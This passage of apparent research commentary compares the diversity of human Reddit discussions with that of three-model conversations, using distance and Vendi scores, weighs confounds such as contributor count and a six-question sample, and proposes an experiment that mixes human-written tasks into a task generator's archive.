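People may be a better source of new directions than a second model. The conversation study compared models with human discussions of six Reddit questions, using equal amounts of text. The average distance from the start was 0.507 for people and 0.367 for models. The Vendi score, divided by the number of texts, was 0.562 for people and 0.249 for models.

Part of the gap arises because a Reddit thread has many contributors, while each model group had only three members. Adjusting for the number of contributors reduced the difference in Vendi scores from 0.313 to 0.225. Six questions are also a small sample, and people answering questions online are not trying to write useful tasks.

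The researchers did not test people and models together and leave open whether human contributions would counteract the narrowing or people would start to repeat the models' ideas. A useful experiment for a task generator would be to add a fixed number of human-written tasks to the archive at regular intervals in one run, add the same number of model-written tasks in another, and compare how many new types of task the generator then produces in each.
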